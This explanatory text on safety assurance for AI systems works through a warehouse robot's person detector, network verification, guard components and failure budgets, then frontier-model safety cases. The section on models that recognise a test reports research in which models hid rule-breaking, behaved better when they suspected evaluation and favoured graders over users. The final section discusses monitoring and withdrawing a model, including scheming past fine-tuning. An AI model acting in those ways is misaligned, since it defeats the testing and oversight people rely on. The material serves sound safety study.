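Such access gives outsiders a real chance to find out if the supplier's claims are false, which Takata's customers lacked. It is less useful for judging whether a model suits a particular buyer, because the evaluators are looking for dangers in the model and in the supplier's safeguards. The robot company would still have to find out for itself how well the model detects people in its warehouse.

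### What engineers can prove about a neural network

A trained network is an exact function, so engineers can prove some things about it. Here is an invented network with only two inputs, the brightness of two points in a picture:

- a = max(0, x − y)
- b = max(0, x + y − 0.8)
- score = 2a − b, where a score above zero means "person"

For a picture with x = 0.6 and y = 0.3, the score is 0.5. Suppose the engineers want to prove that the answer stays the same if each brightness changes by up to 0.05. Then a is at least 0.2 and b is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.2 and the answer is always "person". The proof covers every combination of changes in that range, including those nobody would test.

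If each brightness may change by up to 0.1, the same method gives a minimum of 0.1 for a and a maximum of 0.3 for b. The resulting lower bound on the score is −0.1, so the proof fails, even though the lowest possible score is 0.1. The bound is too low because a is lowest when x = 0.5 and b is highest when x = 0.7, and x cannot have both values in one picture.

An exact method considers two cases for each "max", one where it gives zero and one where it does not. Two such units have at most four combinations of cases, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰. Verification tools can rule out most combinations without examining each one, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

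In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks designed for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 of these units. One property was that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Researchers have since verified image networks with millions of parameters, but they typically prove something much narrower, that small changes to one particular picture do not change the network's answer.

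That kind of result is called pointwise robustness. In their work on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that it is not evidence that a whole system is robust. The robot company could prove it for 10,000 pictures of people and still not be certain how the model will respond to the next person who enters the aisle.

### Why "recognises a person" is hard to specify

The inputs to the aircraft networks were quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers could define "directly ahead" mathematically. A camera picture may consist of a million brightness values, and nobody has a formula for which combinations show a person. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that some vision models may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, while models that plan its movements may be easier to specify.

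*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) attributes part of the difficulty to the operating environment. A self-driving car operates in an open context, where conditions change over time and nobody can list them all and say what the car should do in each. For example, lens flare may distort a camera image, and a manhole cover can produce a false radar reflection. In practice, the training examples replace a specification, so if they include nobody in a hooded raincoat, there is no written requirement that would reveal the omission.

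Their main example is a car's automatic emergency brake. Let S be the set of known safe states, in terms of things like speed and distance. The engineers need to prove that emergency braking, EB, always takes the car from a state in S to another state in S:

EB(S) ⊆ S

This requirement is clear, and engineers can reason about it with the laws of motion. But the car relies on an internal picture of the road that a trained model helps to build. If the model misses a cyclist, the car may hit the cyclist even though a proof of safety is valid for the road in that picture.

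### Putting a simpler component around the model

Engineers can reduce how much they need to know about a model by having a simpler component watch over it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a template for arguing that such an arrangement is safe, with three kinds of guard. For the robot, they might work like this:

| Guard | What it could check | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
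| Environmental | The aisle is bright enough for the camera | Slow the robot down |
| Health | The detector is still sending results on time | Stop the robot |
| Behaviour | The robot is not too fast or too close to an object | Brake |

The company can specify each of these checks exactly and may be able to verify the program that performs them. But the first two guards would not respond if a working detector missed a person in good light. To catch that, the behaviour guard needs information from another source, such as a laser scanner, which could measure the distance to the nearest object without determining whether it is a person.

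Stopping for every nearby object is easier to specify than stopping for people, but it causes more needless stops, and each one could spill the boxes. If the company avoids this by limiting the scanner to a narrow strip ahead, the detector may be the only protection for someone who steps in from the side.

The company also cannot simply multiply the two failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby's shortcut requires a backup that might be perfect, and no scanner is perfect, so the company would have to test how often the scanner and the detector miss the same people.

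### From a system target to a detection rate

A model's detection requirement should come from the system's target, whatever surrounds the model. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) shows the first steps in deriving such a requirement for a car that parks itself. The system's requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian unless the car is stationary. An emergency brake acts when an object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance, so the paper's fault tree traces a collision back to a detection failure.

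They then listed the conditions that could cause such a failure and divided each into measurable ranges. For instance, heavy rain begins at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and visibility in the worst category of fog is below 60 metres. A program refined the limits by learning from simulated runs. Someone should check the result, because the rules in the published example can be inconsistent. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour in dry weather can be within the safe limits under one rule and outside them under another. In heavy rain, visibility of 2 kilometres can fall within the limits while 3 kilometres falls outside them.

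Such limits define where a requirement applies, and the failure budget supplies the number. The robot's detector may miss 7 people in 100,000. Suppose it analyses four pictures in the 0.2 seconds that its contract allows, and one detection is enough to stop the robot. The permitted miss rate for a single picture depends on how the errors are related:

- If the detector's errors are independent from one picture to the next, it may miss the person in about 9% of pictures, because 0.0915⁴ ≈ 0.00007.
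- If it always gives the same answer for the same person, it may miss the person in only 0.007% of pictures.

The two answers differ by a factor of about 1,300, so a supplier's accuracy per picture is not enough to tell whether the detector meets its budget. Suppose the detector misses most people in 5% of pictures, with each miss independent of the others, but misses 1 person in 20,000 in every picture. It fails on about 5.6 demands in 100,000, which is within the budget. If it instead misses 1 person in 10,000 in every picture, it fails on about 10.6 demands in 100,000, which is over the budget. The average miss rate per picture is about 5% in both cases.

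The company also needs a limit on false alarms. Four pictures every 0.2 seconds is 72,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 pictures would cause about six needless stops in an eight-hour shift. Each of the 42,800 test demands must still be an encounter with people, not a single picture.

### Models that recognise a test

If the company also uses a general-purpose model to plan the robots' work, tests of that model may be unrepresentative for another reason. The model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently. This concern has come up in practice. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to act covertly, for example by hiding that they had broken a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

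But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers varied their awareness of this and found that it reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement, so the rate in ordinary use might be higher than 0.4%.

Apollo Research also reports from its joint work with OpenAI that, as training by reward continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what a user asked for. Such a model would tend to do best when it expects to be graded. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives models' awareness of tests as one reason why testing only the finished model is not enough. Another is that a model may already do harm while its developer uses it internally, long before release.

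A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken a test record. Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests, which would normally support a pfd of 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises some of them and always behaves well when it does, only the others are informative about ordinary use:

| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests | Supported pfd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
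| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| All | 0 | None |

The company does not know which row applies, and cannot find out by running more tests of the same kind. A perfect record may even be a warning sign, as in Salako and Zhao's example of tests that cannot reveal a fault. The company could instead build tests from records of real work, then check whether adding or removing signs of a test changes the model's behaviour. Closely supervised use provides better evidence because the demands on the model are real, although the model may also respond to signs of supervision.

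The person detector is different because it only labels pictures, so it has no reason to behave better when it is being tested. But it can still learn to rely on something specific to the test site. If everyone in its training pictures wore the test team's yellow vests, it may do well in the company's tests but miss a visitor in a grey coat.

### Taking a dangerous model offline within a week

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in part of a hypothetical safety case for an advanced AI model. The safety case's main claim is that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Developers cannot test a model for types of attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument relies partly on withdrawing the model quickly if one appears. The developer claims that it needs at most seven days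 to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline.

| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence including the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 60% | 48% |
| Revision: the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 81% |
| Removal: the developer takes the model offline within one day of the main claim becoming false | 80% | 56% |

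The last column is lower because each step also depends on a side-claim. For removal, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test resembled a real emergency. If the assessor is 70% confident of that, confidence in removal falls from 80% to 56%. A company under commercial pressure, for example, might not follow its own procedure in a real emergency.

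Barrett and colleagues assumed the starting values to illustrate the calculation rather than getting them from experts. Separately, they tested getting probabilities from a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst and asked each for an estimate. The copies then received a summary of the answers and gave new estimates, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were closer to how often events occurred than those from the forecasting site Metaculus.

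Barrett and colleagues used the panel to estimate how likely eight defeaters of the safety case were to hold. Seven received between 62% and 73%. One of these, the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, received 67%, which makes the assumed 80% for removal seem too high. The eighth, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning, received 19%.

Ten repeated runs gave similar results, but this shows only that the method is repeatable. Fifty copies of one model are likely to share its errors, even when they are given different job titles. The model's knowledge also ended in October 2023, so the 19% figure does not reflect Apollo Research's December 2024 report that several advanced models could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal.

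For the three subclaims in the table, multiplication gives:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.218, or about 22%

Adding the doubts would give 52 + 19 + 44 = 115%, which leaves no confidence. Barrett and colleagues presented multiplication as a method for independent claims, and pointed out that these three might not be independent because the same team and budget could affect them all. Bloomfield and Rushby replied that multiplication is exact here even without independence. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, since the revision subclaim starts from an attack that the developer has detected, and the removal subclaim starts from a safety claim that has become false.

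The result is the exact chance that all three steps meet their own deadlines. The seven-day claim could be true more often, because time saved in one step can make up for a delay in another. If detection took two days and revision only three, the developer could still remove the model by the sixth day.

The calculation can help the developer decide what to improve first:

| Change | Confidence that every step is on time |
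|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Raise revision to 90% | 24% |
| Raise removal to 90% | 35% |
| Raise detection to 90% | 41% |

Better monitoring would help most, although improving removal might be the better choice if it took much less work. Barrett and colleagues likewise recommend ranking defeaters by their effect on the argument, how likely they are to hold, and how much work they would take to resolve.

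The argument is also far from meeting a demanding target such as 95% overall confidence. The calculation has seven inputs: the evidence for each of the three subclaims, their side-claims, and a further side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay. Each would need about 99.3% confidence for the overall figure to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about how people will act in an emergency, and the full safety case contains many more claims.

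The 22% figure concerns only the developer's response after a new type of attack appears. It does not include how likely such an attack is or how much damage it would do in a week, so it is not the probability that the model is safe. Because its inputs are assumptions, it also cannot justify releasing or withholding the model.

Even a developer with real data would struggle to quantify how well monitoring detects attacks. The developer relies on monitoring because it cannot foresee new types of attack, but to judge the remaining risk it has to estimate how likely monitoring is to miss one and how much harm would follow. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends more on limiting the damage from an attack than on predicting it.
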